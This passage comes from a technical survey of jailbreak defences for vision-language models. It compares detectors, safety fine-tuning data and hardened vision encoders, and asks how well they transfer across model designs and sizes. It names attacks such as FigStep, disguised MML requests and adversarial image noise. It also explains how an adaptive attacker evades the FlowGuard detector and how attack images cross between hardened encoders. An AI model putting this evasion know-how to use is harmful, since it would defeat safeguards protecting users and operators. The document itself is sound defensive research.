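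The false positive rate on new targets is also uncertain. The paper reports a rate of 2.4% for LLaVA-1.5 at the default threshold, but no separate rate for the other models. A stricter threshold lowered the LLaVA rate to 0.1%, the limit that Azov and colleagues used, but raised the average attack success rate from 8.2% to 14.8%. For many uses this would be a good trade-off, and a defender can check whether it holds on a new target by testing with harmless data and a modest set of attacks.

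An attacker who knows about FlowGuard can try to keep the four features close to normal. In a test, the attack's success rate fell from 94.5% to 42.1% as the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection. The paper counts the weaker attack as detected because its average score was 0.61, but scores for attacks and harmless inputs now overlapped considerably, so some successful attacks probably got through.

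### Training with attacks or without them

Training only on harmless data has a known weakness. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, argue that such detectors tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with attacks. Their own method, RCS, uses examples of both. It trains a small network that takes hidden states from a layer important for safety and moves harmful and harmless inputs apart. One version then scores an input by

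score = d_harmless − d_malicious

Each *d* is the distance to one of the nearest stored examples of that kind, so a high score means the input is closer to known attacks than to harmless inputs. An unfamiliar harmless input should be far from both and score near zero.

FlowGuard's results support the opposite choice. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the same four features, using attacks from MM-SafetyBench. They scored how well it ranked attacks above harmless inputs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier scored 0.98 on MM-SafetyBench but only 0.61 and 0.56 on two other collections, while the isolation forest scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on all three. Training a detector on attacks from only one source can evidently make it unreliable on others. SALLIE and RCS used attacks from several sources in Azov and colleagues' tests, but the missed injections on Gemma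 3 show that variety doesn't guarantee success either.

### RCS and HiddenDetect in the same test

Azov and colleagues ran RCS on three of their models with the same data as SALLIE, and chose RCS's layer and threshold under the same false positive limit. They also tested HiddenDetect, but only on LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Detector | Model | F1, text | F1, images | False positives, text | False positives, images |
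|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, fully calibrated | Phi-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, fully calibrated | Gemma 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE, fully calibrated | SmolVLM2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |
| RCS | Phi-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 32% | 9% |
| RCS | Gemma 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 4% | 34% |
| RCS | SmolVLM2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 7% | 1% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 2% | 0% |

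RCS had a higher F1 than SALLIE on Phi-3.5, but it flagged nearly a third of harmless texts on that model and a third of harmless images on Gemma 3. It did worse with its own rule for choosing a threshold, which gives less weight to false positives, and flagged about nine in ten harmless images on all three models. Both detectors were weak on SmolVLM2, which suggests that the last token's hidden state in that model doesn't separate attacks from harmless inputs well.

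Refitting RCS also gave inconsistent results. Its network starts from random weights, so the researchers trained it three times on each model and averaged the results. On text inputs to Gemma 3, the three runs had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. A defender who refitted RCS only once might get an excellent detector or a nearly useless one from the same data. Defenders should train several and compare them on held-out inputs. SALLIE trains no network, so it gives the same result every time.

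This comparison calls for some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing detector. However, they gave RCS more training data than its original implementation used, and they report results under both RCS's threshold rule and their own.

HiddenDetect needs less from the defender than SALLIE or RCS. Jiang, Gao and colleagues describe it in *HiddenDetect* (2025) as requiring no tuning. But its refusal vector is specific to one model, and the useful layers may also differ between models. In the first version of the paper, plots for LLaVA-1.6 show harmful and harmless inputs mixed in the early layers, furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, and overlapping again at the last layer. A defender therefore has to rebuild the vector and find suitable layers for each target model.

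Those plots used FigStep attacks, but HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep images when Azov and colleagues tested it on the same model. The strict false positive limit is a likely reason. HiddenDetect flagged none of the 460 harmless images, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the attacks while flagging few harmless images. The researchers never moved HiddenDetect to another model, so the result is weak evidence about how well it transfers.

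### A separate detector with fixed thresholds

A defence by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to unchanged transfer, because its detector does not read the target's hidden states or probabilities. The detector is a small classifier built on CLIP and trained on 520 harmful and 520 harmless inputs. It gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- Below the lower threshold, the target answers as usual.
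- Between the thresholds, the system adds examples of safe behaviour just before the request.
- Above the upper threshold, the system refuses.

The researchers learned the thresholds with a target model in place, so that the target would answer harmless questions correctly and refuse harmful ones. They kept the weights of both the detector and the target fixed.

The paper states that its main experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B used the same thresholds for every dataset. An appendix adds that the same detector and thresholds were used on four other models, with nothing adjusted for each one. The paper does not name the model used to learn the thresholds, though Qwen3-VL-8B seems likely.

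The table shows attack success rates without and with the defence. The first attack places eight harmful examples with altered images before the request.

| Model | Harmful examples | Relative reduction | FigStep | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% → 33.9% | 0.50 | 28.0% → 10.5% | 59.2 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% → 31.6% | 0.51 | not tested | 69.3 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% → 25.6% | 0.56 | 15.0% → 7.5% | 72.1 → 71.5 |
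| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.9% → 24.4% | 0.53 | 11.5% → 6.5% | 79.1 → 78.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.3% → 24.5% | 0.52 | 17.5% → 5.8% | 74.3 → 74.0 |

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the source, retention against the harmful examples is at least 0.90 on every other model. This is good evidence that the settings transfer unchanged, but it covers only two model families, and about a quarter to a third of the attacks still succeeded. Retention against FigStep varies more, from 0.87 to 1.34, partly because the undefended rates are low.

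The transfer still depends on how the target responds to the added examples. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the system refused 25% of image attacks outright and added examples to 75%. Refusals alone lowered the attack success rate from 57.7% to 46.8%, and the added examples alone lowered it to 34.9%. The detector gives an input the same score on every target, but a model that responds weakly to examples would lose much of this protection. Adding examples to every input without a detector lowered the rate only to 38.1%, although it should have protected at least as well as adding them to 75%. The two tests may have used different examples.

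If the same fixed detector protects several models, an attacker can study it once and use what they learn against all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks designed to lower the detector's score and still work on the target. At the largest change they allowed, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, not far below the undefended rate, and it rose by a similar amount on the other models. Training the detector to resist such changes lowered the Qwen3-VL-8B rate to 40.8%.

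## Reusing safety training data or a hardened vision encoder

A defender can also make the target model safer by changing its weights. The defender can't copy the changed weights to a model of another design, because that model has no matching weights. But the defender can train the new model on the same safety data, or harden a component that several models share and install it in each.

### VLGuard's training data

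*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the VLGuard training set, built from 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful, such as hateful memes. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers. Each harmful image has one instruction, with an answer explaining why the image is unsafe. Each harmless image has two instructions, a safe one with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal, so a model can't learn to decide from the image alone whether to refuse. This gives about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs.

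A defender can mix these pairs into a model's original training data or use them to train a finished model further. For the second method, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 examples from the model's own training data. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two A100 processors.

The table shows results before and after this further training. The first three columns give the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse, and the last column gives the share of harmless text questions it refused.

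| Model | FigStep | Harmful images | Harmless images, harmful instructions | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4% → 0% | 72.6% → 0.2% | 87.5% → 0.9% | 8.8% → 19.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.9% → 0% | 55.9% → 0% | 80.7% → 1.3% | 14.8% → 22.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 93.6% → 2.0% | 87.3% → 12.4% | 88.2% → 5.2% | 11.2% → 18.8% |

With LLaVA-1.5-7B as the reference, retention on MiniGPT-v2 is 0.98 for FigStep but 0.86 for harmful images. These figures count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. In blind comparisons, human evaluators also found a somewhat smaller improvement on MiniGPT-v2, preferring the trained model's answers to harmful requests 77% to 90% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% on LLaVA.

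The same data can be much less effective on another model, as Weng and colleagues found when they tested Qwen-VL against FigStep. The reason is unknown, so a defender can't assume that a dataset that works on one model will work as well on another.

Zong and colleagues varied the data on LLaVA-1.5-7B to see which parts mattered:

- **Ordinary examples:** After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused 58% of the harmless text questions. Adding 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data lowered this to 19%, and 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset, Alpaca, worked equally well. A defender can therefore retrain a model whose developer hasn't published its training data.
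- **Images:** A text-only safety dataset stopped nearly all plain harmful text requests, but FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time. Existing safety data for text models can't replace VLGuard.
- **Kinds of harm:** Training on 500 images with no privacy examples still led the model to refuse all the harmful privacy images in the test.

Models may also need different amounts of repair. MiniGPT-v2 answered 19% of plain harmful text requests, although the text model it was built from had refused them all. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose only from 3% to 6%. Zong and colleagues found some harmful examples in LLaVA's image training data, but removing them and retraining restored only part of the lost safety.

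### VLGuard and CoCa on LLaVA-1.5

CoCa amplifies the effect of a written safety principle on each token's score, without changing the model's weights. Suppose "Sure" scores 5.0 without the principle and 4.5 with it, while "Sorry" scores 3.0 and 4.0. The principle alone doesn't change the choice, because "Sure" still scores higher. If CoCa takes the scores with the principle and adds twice the change the principle made to each, "Sure" falls to 3.5 and "Sorry" rises to 6.0, so the model begins with a refusal.

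CoCa uses no learned components from a source model, so a defender can apply it to any target model that exposes its token scores. However, it can only amplify the change that the principle makes to those scores, so it has little effect when that change is small.

Jia and colleagues tested VLGuard training and CoCa on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard training lowered the FigStep attack's success rate from 15.47% to zero, and CoCa lowered it to nearly zero. Both defences also stopped most HIMRD attacks. The CS-DJ attack never succeeded, even on the undefended model, so it can't be used to judge either defence.

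VLGuard did slightly worse than no defence against MML, the attack that disguises a request. The paper's table shows the attack's success rate rising from 0.67% to 1.13%, but its text gives a rise from 0.93% to 1.73%. With about 1,500 requests, these are increases from 10 to 17 successes and from 14 to 26. The smaller increase could easily be chance, and the larger one is of borderline significance. CoCa lowered the rate to 0.07%, but it was already below 1% without a defence.

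Jia and colleagues' comparison tests these two defences on only one target and doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether CoCa transfers or whether its low rates come from refusing too much.

### Hardening an encoder that several models share

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo have different connectors and language models, but both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as their vision encoder and leave it unchanged during training. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, hardened this encoder once and installed it in both. Their method, FARE, minimises

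L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², over all images z within ε of x

φ is the encoder in training, φ_orig is the frozen original, and ε limits how much each pixel of *z* may differ from *x*. For each training image, a ten-step search looks for the noise that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original output on the clean image. Training then reduces that distance. It needs no labels and used about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP.

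The clean image is one of the allowed values of *z*, so a low loss also keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original. The connector receives nearly the same vectors as before, so neither it nor the language model needs retraining.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify noisy images correctly. Its loss depends only on the direction of the encoder's output vector, so the vector's length can change freely. This doesn't affect CLIP's own classification, but a connector also uses the length.

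The table gives the average score on two captioning tasks and two sets of questions about images. The attacker optimised noise against each version of the model to make its answers wrong.

| Model | Encoder | Clean images | Noise up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FARE, ε = 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |
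| OpenFlamingo-9B | Original | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | FARE, ε = 2/255 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

The component transferred unchanged, since the same weights helped two vision-language models built on different language models. The protection is partial, and training against stronger noise reduces accuracy on clean images more.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, propose a similar replacement encoder, Sim-CLIP+. They pass a clean image and a noisy copy through the same encoder and maximise the cosine similarity of the two outputs, R_c and R_p:

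L = −½ [ cos(R_p, stop(R_c)) + cos(R_c, stop(R_p)) ]

"Stop" means that training treats that output as fixed. Each output serves in turn as the target for the other, which helps prevent the encoder from getting a perfect score by giving every image the same output.

FARE compares the new encoder's output for a noisy image with the original encoder's output, whereas Sim-CLIP+ compares two outputs of the encoder being trained. The Sim-CLIP+ loss therefore doesn't directly tie the new encoder to the old one, and like TeCoA's loss, it ignores vector length. The new encoder starts from CLIP and may stay close enough to it to work with an existing connector, but a defender should check accuracy on clean images after installing it.

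### Which models can use the hardened encoder

The hardened CLIP encoder does not fit a model built on a different encoder. For example, Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP-2, and its connector is designed for a different kind of vector, taken from several levels of the encoder.

Reusing a CLIP encoder hardened with FARE can also fail in a model that started with the same original encoder but trained it further. That model's connector is trained to work with the new outputs, while the FARE encoder reproduces the old ones. Suppose the original encoder represents a picture as (2, 1) and the further-trained one as (1, 3). The hardened encoder still gives roughly (2, 1), which the connector may process as a different picture.

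For a model whose vision encoder was trained further, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to that encoder after the model's training is complete. The further-trained encoder would then serve as φ_orig, and FARE would have to be run again for each model. Before trying a ready-made hardened encoder, a defender can check whether the target's encoder weights are identical to the public CLIP weights. If they are, the replacement should be compatible.

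Encoders with similar names may have different weights. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE training to two larger OpenCLIP encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, and found that it also worked for image classification. InstructBLIP's ViT-g/14 comes from a different project, EVA-CLIP, so the hardened OpenCLIP version would not be a direct replacement.

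### Protection against jailbreaks

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They optimised a separate attack image against each version of the encoder and paired it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful answer.

| Noise limit | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
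| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Noise at 32/255 added 16 harmful answers with the original encoder but only 3 with FARE. FARE did not reduce the 12 or 13 harmful answers that the model gave without noise, because those come from the request and the language model's weak refusals. A target that refuses more text requests should therefore be safer with the same encoder.

The test used only 40 requests, so the small differences between FARE and TeCoA are not meaningful. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the protection, since later attacks could be stronger. They did not repeat it on OpenFlamingo, so the evidence that one encoder protects two models comes from attacks that cause wrong answers, not from jailbreaks.

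FARE can't be expected to stop FigStep or other attacks that put readable text in an image. These images contain no optimised noise, and FARE trains the encoder to preserve its original output on clean images. A request split between a harmless-looking picture and harmless-looking text should get through for the same reason, and a text-only jailbreak never reaches the vision encoder. Hossain and Imteaj also designed Sim-CLIP+ mainly to resist optimised noise.

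A hardened encoder may still appear to help a little against FigStep because it reads text in images less accurately. LLaVA's score on text-reading questions fell from 37.1 to 27.6 with the stronger version of FARE. Measuring reading accuracy alongside FigStep's success rate would help testers avoid counting this loss as protection.

### Newer encoders and current models

Much of the newer work is still about CLIP. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE and TeCoA and reports better results than either alone. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains the encoder with full captions instead of short class labels.

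In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained from the start on noisy images and captions from the web. These encoders don't match LLaVA's existing connector, so Malik and colleagues had to train the connector and language model to work with them.

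Under the strongest noise attack, one of these encoders had an average captioning score of 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE, and question-answering accuracy of 25.9%, compared with 14.2%. It did better on clean images too. The paper also reports far fewer toxic answers to jailbreak images, although the training included no jailbreaks. However, the new encoder lacks FARE's advantage of being easy to swap into an existing model.

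Malik and colleagues offer a less compute-intensive way to choose an encoder before this retraining. They fit a linear map from the candidate's outputs to CLIP's, then test how well the mapped outputs classify noisy images. Encoders trained on noisy images with captions did well on this test and later in LLaVA, while one trained only to classify noisy images did poorly in both.

With an ordinary CLIP encoder, training the whole model on noisy images lowered LLaVA's captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection against the strongest attack. Training on noisy images helped with a hardened encoder, but only if the encoder stayed fixed. Training the encoder too lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

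Adding random noise to images is a simple baseline for all these encoders. When Malik and colleagues added noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA, the model's performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the hardened models. The attacker knew that the defence added noise but didn't know the exact noise. The researchers don't claim that the method protects against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Anyone proposing to retrain a model around a new encoder should still first show that the encoder does better than added noise.

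*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a different defence on Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to a current model family. Qwen3-VL's encoder differs from LLaVA's, so the researchers generated 2,000 new attack images for it and refitted the defence. The best noise limit for training also changed, and a lower one was enough for Qwen3-VL. The tests covered captioning and questions about images, so they don't show whether the defence stops jailbreaks.

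### Attacks that fail on another CLIP model

An ordinary encoder can appear robust to attack images made on a different encoder. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, made attack images on one CLIP model and tested them on CLIP models of other designs, none of them hardened. When the images were made on ViT-B/32 with noise of up to 8/255, the other models kept at least 75% of their clean-image accuracy.

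Fu and colleagues call this "proxy adversarial robustness", but it gives no protection against someone who attacks the encoder directly. Noise of only 1/255, optimised on ViT-B/32 itself, cut that model's average accuracy from 59.9% to 17.4%. The proxy robustness finding is closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' result that attack images often fail on new models.

Fu and colleagues used the effect to train a more robust encoder. They created adversarial images against ViT-B/32, fed them to an unchanged ViT-B/16, and trained ViT-B/32 to match ViT-B/16's predictions. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 17.4% to 35.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. Under a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 11.4%.

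This could spare a defender from first building a hardened teacher, but the tests covered only image classification. The training also matches predictions rather than the encoder's original output vectors, so the resulting encoder may not fit an existing connector the way a FARE encoder does.

Hardened encoders may share more weaknesses than ordinary ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, placed FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP encoders in LLaVA and found that images optimised against one encoder could also make LLaVA answer wrongly when it used another. Images optimised against the original CLIP transferred only weakly to the hardened versions. A defender who installs a hardened encoder should test it with images optimised against other public hardened encoders, because attacks made on ordinary CLIP will make it look safer than it is.

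## Moving a defence to a larger or smaller model

Models in one family share a design and a training recipe, but they rarely differ only in size, so a defence may not transfer easily between them. A larger model may have different training data or more safety training, and it is usually better at reading images, following instructions and decoding puzzles. Any of these differences can change how well a defence works, so comparing one developer's small model with another's large one is weak evidence about the effect of size.

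*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) illustrates this with text-only models. Attacks succeeded in 62.0% of attempts on a 7B Mistral model, 30.8% on a 3B Llama 3.2 and 18.4% on an 8B Llama 3.1. A defence that rewords each request before the target model receives it cut the success rate from 45% to 5% on the 8B Llama, but the rate on the 7B Mistral rose from 50% to 60%. The paper calls these results provisional because its judge had known defects, and each rate comes from only 20 requests. The rise on Mistral may therefore be due to chance, but two models of nearly the same size clearly responded differently.

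Comparing models within one family comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Gemma 3 suits this well because its models share one vision encoder across sizes, while the Gemma 4 models do not.

Even within a well-matched family, some defences don't work on a different model size without changes. The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 use the same encoder, but their hidden states have 4,096 dimensions in the 7B model and 5,120 in the 13B model, so a defender has to refit a stored direction, a soft prompt or a hidden-state detector. The defender can reuse image noise, a text suffix, a hardened encoder or a guard model without changing it.

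### Undefended models of different sizes

Whether a larger model is easier or harder to attack depends on the attack. *BadNAVer* (2025) used 400 harmful instructions of each kind to test models that guide an agent through its surroundings. The table compares two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Kind of instruction | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| With a jailbreak prompt | 67.8% | 54.3% |
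| Disguised | 79.8% | 94.3% |

The larger model was more vulnerable to disguised instructions and less vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, and both differences are too large to be chance. The difference for direct instructions is small enough to be chance. The paper concludes that larger models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better, but the jailbreak prompt results don't fit that conclusion.

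Other studies also disagree on whether larger models are more robust. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) found that attacks with video succeeded more often on the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL than on the 7B version. *Align is not Enough* (2025) reports that robustness tends to increase with size, but its main comparison, from a 6B Yi-VL to a 17B CogVLM, uses a different model family at each size, so differences in safety training could explain the trend.

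Even within a family, then, a tester has to measure the undefended rate at each size.

### Defences tested at more than one size

In *UNIGUARD*, Oh and colleagues tested their noise and suffix on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with harmful images from the VLGuard test set. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 73.1% to 1.3% on the 7B model and from 61.8% to 1.0% on the 13B model. Both relative reductions are 0.98, so the defence retains essentially all of its effect in either direction.

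The two models share an encoder and a vocabulary, which favours transfer. However, the result may not show transfer, because Oh and colleagues do not say which size they optimised the noise and suffix on, or whether they repeated the search for the other size. They also report no refusal rate for the harmless inputs in the same test set, so the defence may have reached these low rates partly by making the models refuse too often.

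The result also depends heavily on the attack. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* used the version of UniGuard with a written sentence as a baseline and found that it lowered FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 84.0% to 68.1%. If a defence keeps its full effect between two model sizes on one set of images, that is therefore weak evidence about other attacks.

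Hossain and Imteaj installed their hardened encoder, Sim-CLIP+, in two versions of LLaVA, one built on Vicuna 7B and the other on Llama 2 13B. This is unchanged transfer because both versions used the same encoder, but they differed in language model as well as size. In the table, the rows for toxic text give the share of answers with at least one toxic attribute, and the other rows give attack success rates.

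| Attack | 7B Vicuna | Relative reduction | 13B Llama 2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, pixel noise | 34.0% → 19.3% | 0.43 | 28.0% → 15.0% | 0.46 |
| Toxic text, noise up to 16/255 | 52% → 40% | 0.23 | 43% → 34% | 0.21 |
| Toxic text, noise up to 128/255 | 65% → 42% | 0.35 | 62% → 34% | 0.45 |
| HADES, violence | 96.0% → 72.3% | 0.25 | 84.0% → 64.1% | 0.24 |
| HADES, toxic requests | 92.0% → 74.0% | 0.20 | 82.0% → 73.3% | 0.11 |

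The encoder helped both models by similar amounts, as one would expect of a component that runs before the language model. The tests, with 25 requests for ImgJP and 100 for the toxic-text attack, were too small to show whether the encoder worked slightly better at one size.

The 13B model was safer in every row, with or without the new encoder. Hossain and Imteaj attribute its lower ImgJP rates to Llama 2's extensive safety training, and do not credit its size. Another possible cause is that they optimised the ImgJP images on a MiniGPT-4 that uses the 7B Vicuna, which may have made the attack more effective against the LLaVA with the same language model.

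The best evidence that a defence can move between sizes unchanged comes from Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, who used the same detector and thresholds on four sizes of Qwen3-VL and found that the relative reduction varied little. But their detector does not read the target's hidden states, so the result may not extend to defences that do. The largest model also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure it is smaller than the 8B model.

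### FlowGuard on a 70B language model

One test of FlowGuard used a much larger model, made by joining the 70B version of Llama 3.1 to a CLIP encoder and training only the connector between them. The detector was refitted to this model, as it had been for the smaller ones. With FlowGuard in place, nine attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, compared with about 9.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text-only attacks remained the hardest to stop, with success rates of 8.6% to 12.2%, while attacks that used images succeeded 5.0% to 8.4% of the time.

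*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* takes this as evidence that the detector's signal persists at larger scale. The result is consistent with that, but the paper gives no undefended rate for the 70B model. The same attacks succeeded about 70% of the time on undefended LLaVA. At that rate, the relative reduction on the 70B model would be 0.89, but at an undefended rate of 20% it would be 0.61.

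A lower undefended rate is plausible for the 70B model because its language model, unlike LLaVA-1.5's, kept the weights it had after text safety training. The two targets therefore differ in training as well as size. The researchers also assembled the 70B model themselves, so a commercial model of that size may behave differently. The paper gives no false positive rate for the 70B model.

The target's size also affects how much computation such a defence needs. FlowGuard runs the target three times, so it needs more computation as the target grows, while a guard model needs the same amount per input whatever the target's size. In the paper's main comparison, FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per input and Llama Guard 4 took 2.3, but FlowGuard could be the slower of the two on a 70B target.

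### Larger source models for steering

The size of the source model can also matter. Poppi and colleagues repeated their transfer of safety directions to the image generator Flux1-Schnell with larger source models. They replaced the 8B Llama 3.1 with the 70B version, Mistral 7B with Mixtral 8x7B, and the 9B Qwen3.5 with the 27B version.

The larger Qwen model made almost no difference. Directions from the larger Llama and Mistral models damaged the pictures less but left more of them unsafe. Poppi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models may spread safety distinctions over many directions, so that a single average direction captures less of them.

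The method's scaling step offers a simpler explanation. The length of the vector added to the generator's hidden states is

length = α · m_target · ( ‖v_source‖ / m_source )

Here α is the chosen strength, ‖v_source‖ is the length of the source's safety direction, and each *m* is the median distance of that model's hidden states for harmless text from their average. If the ratio in brackets were 0.5 for the small source and 0.3 for the large one, the large source's direction would push the generator 40% less at the same α. That would leave more unsafe pictures and do less damage, whatever the quality of the direction. Comparing the sources at equal image quality, rather than at equal α, would separate the two explanations.

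The experiment used one target, an image generator rather than a vision-language model. Its results give a defender no reason to prefer a larger source and little basis for predicting what would happen with jailbreaks.

### Attacks that work only on more capable models

A more capable target can be vulnerable to attacks that had no effect on the source. The clearest case is MML, which disguises a request so that the model must decode it before answering. The table shows Jia and colleagues' results, including success rates for three other attacks. The alignment score rates how well the answers to MML addressed the request, on a scale from 1 to 5.

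| Target | MML | MML alignment score | FigStep | CS-DJ | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.67% | not given | 15.47% | 0% | 20.20% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.33% | 1.19 | 44.53% | 25.60% | 24.53% |
| Kimi-VL | 10.27% | 1.79 | 39.93% | 39.47% | 19.87% |
| GLM-4.1V | 22.67% | 2.66 | 51.27% | 30.93% | 43.07% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.62% | 3.29 | 30.93% | 38.07% | 7.53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.73% | 3.62 | 28.33% | 21.60% | 44.33% |
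| GPT-4o | 56.60% | 3.85 | 9.67% | 23.00% | 12.87% |
| GPT-5 | 15.27% | 2.42 | 4.20% | 9.73% | 5.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.53% | 2.27 | 4.20% | 14.27% | 0.53% |

DeepSeek-VL2 resisted MML better than any other model here, but it was the second most vulnerable to FigStep. It could read printed words and often complied with them, so its resistance to MML probably doesn't come from strong safety training.

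The alignment scores support the idea that Kimi-VL failed to decode the requests, but average scores are tied to success rates by definition, because Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer scores at least 3 for alignment. The failed attempts are more informative. Since every success on Kimi-VL scored at least 3, its failed attempts averaged at most 1.65. Even if every success on the other two models scored 5, failed attempts averaged at least 1.95 on GPT-5 and 2.05 on Claude Sonnet 4. Kimi-VL therefore failed in a different way, giving answers less related to the request than those of models that mostly refuse.

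An attack can score low even when the model has the ability the attack relies on. Another attack, QR-Attack, never succeeded on Qwen3-VL-Flash, and the answers averaged only 1.22 for alignment. But FigStep succeeded in 21.13% of attempts on the same model, so the model could evidently read text in images. A filter or a technical fault may have stopped the QR-Attack requests. A tester can check for inability by disguising harmless requests in the same way and counting how many the model answers correctly.

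LLaVA-1.5 has no alignment score, so its resistance to MML could have a cause other than inability. Inability is still the most likely explanation, given how often the model complied with HIMRD.

A weak source model provides almost no evidence about how well a defence works against disguised requests, because it rarely decodes them. Suppose a model decodes a fraction *u* of these requests and complies with a fraction *c* of those it decodes. Its attack success rate is then *uc*. With *c* = 0.6, the rate is 0.6% for a weak source with *u* = 0.01 and 54% for a capable target with *u* = 0.9. A defence that halves *c* lowers these rates to 0.3% and 27%. The relative reduction is the same, but a defender who looked only at the source's defended rate would think the attack was solved.

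In practice, the defender couldn't measure the reduction on the source either, because the undefended rate is too close to zero. Fitting a defence is just as difficult, because using MML to collect the 50 jailbreaks that JRS-Rem needs would take about 15,000 attempts at DeepSeek-VL2's success rate, compared with about 90 on Gemma 3.

A more capable model is not more vulnerable to every attack. Qwen3-VL-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus are commercial models from the same family, though Jia and colleagues do not give their sizes. MML succeeded in 20.27% of attempts on Flash, the lighter version, and 52.20% on Plus, while FigStep succeeded in 21.13% on Flash and 13.87% on Plus. GPT-5 resisted both attacks far better than GPT-4o, so later safety training can outweigh the added risk of greater ability.

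### Whether more capable targets are easier to protect

Greater ability could also help defences such as AdaShield and ECSO, which rely on the target to follow instructions or judge harm.

The results on GPT-4o are partly consistent with this. AdaShield's fixed prompt cut the success rates of FigStep and HIMRD by almost 90%, but MML's by only a third. ECSO halved MML's rate and barely changed FigStep's. GPT-4o could decode MML's requests well enough to answer them, but it often failed to treat them as harmful even when prompted to check.

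Tests within one model family give limited support for moving a defence between sizes. AdaShield's prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by about as much on the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 as on the 13B version. The similar reductions across sizes of Qwen3-VL also support this, because the defence used there relies partly on how the target model responds to added examples.

Long and colleagues provide better evidence with a defence that adds a safety prompt and replaces the image with a caption. On MM-SafetyBench, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 21 points on the 7B LLaVA-1.5 and 40 points on the 13B model. The defence was much more usable on the larger model because it refused far fewer harmless requests, but it was also less safe because it let more harmful ones through.

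Very small models may lack what some defences need, which is one possible reason for SALLIE's poor results on SmolVLM2.

### How old the tested models are

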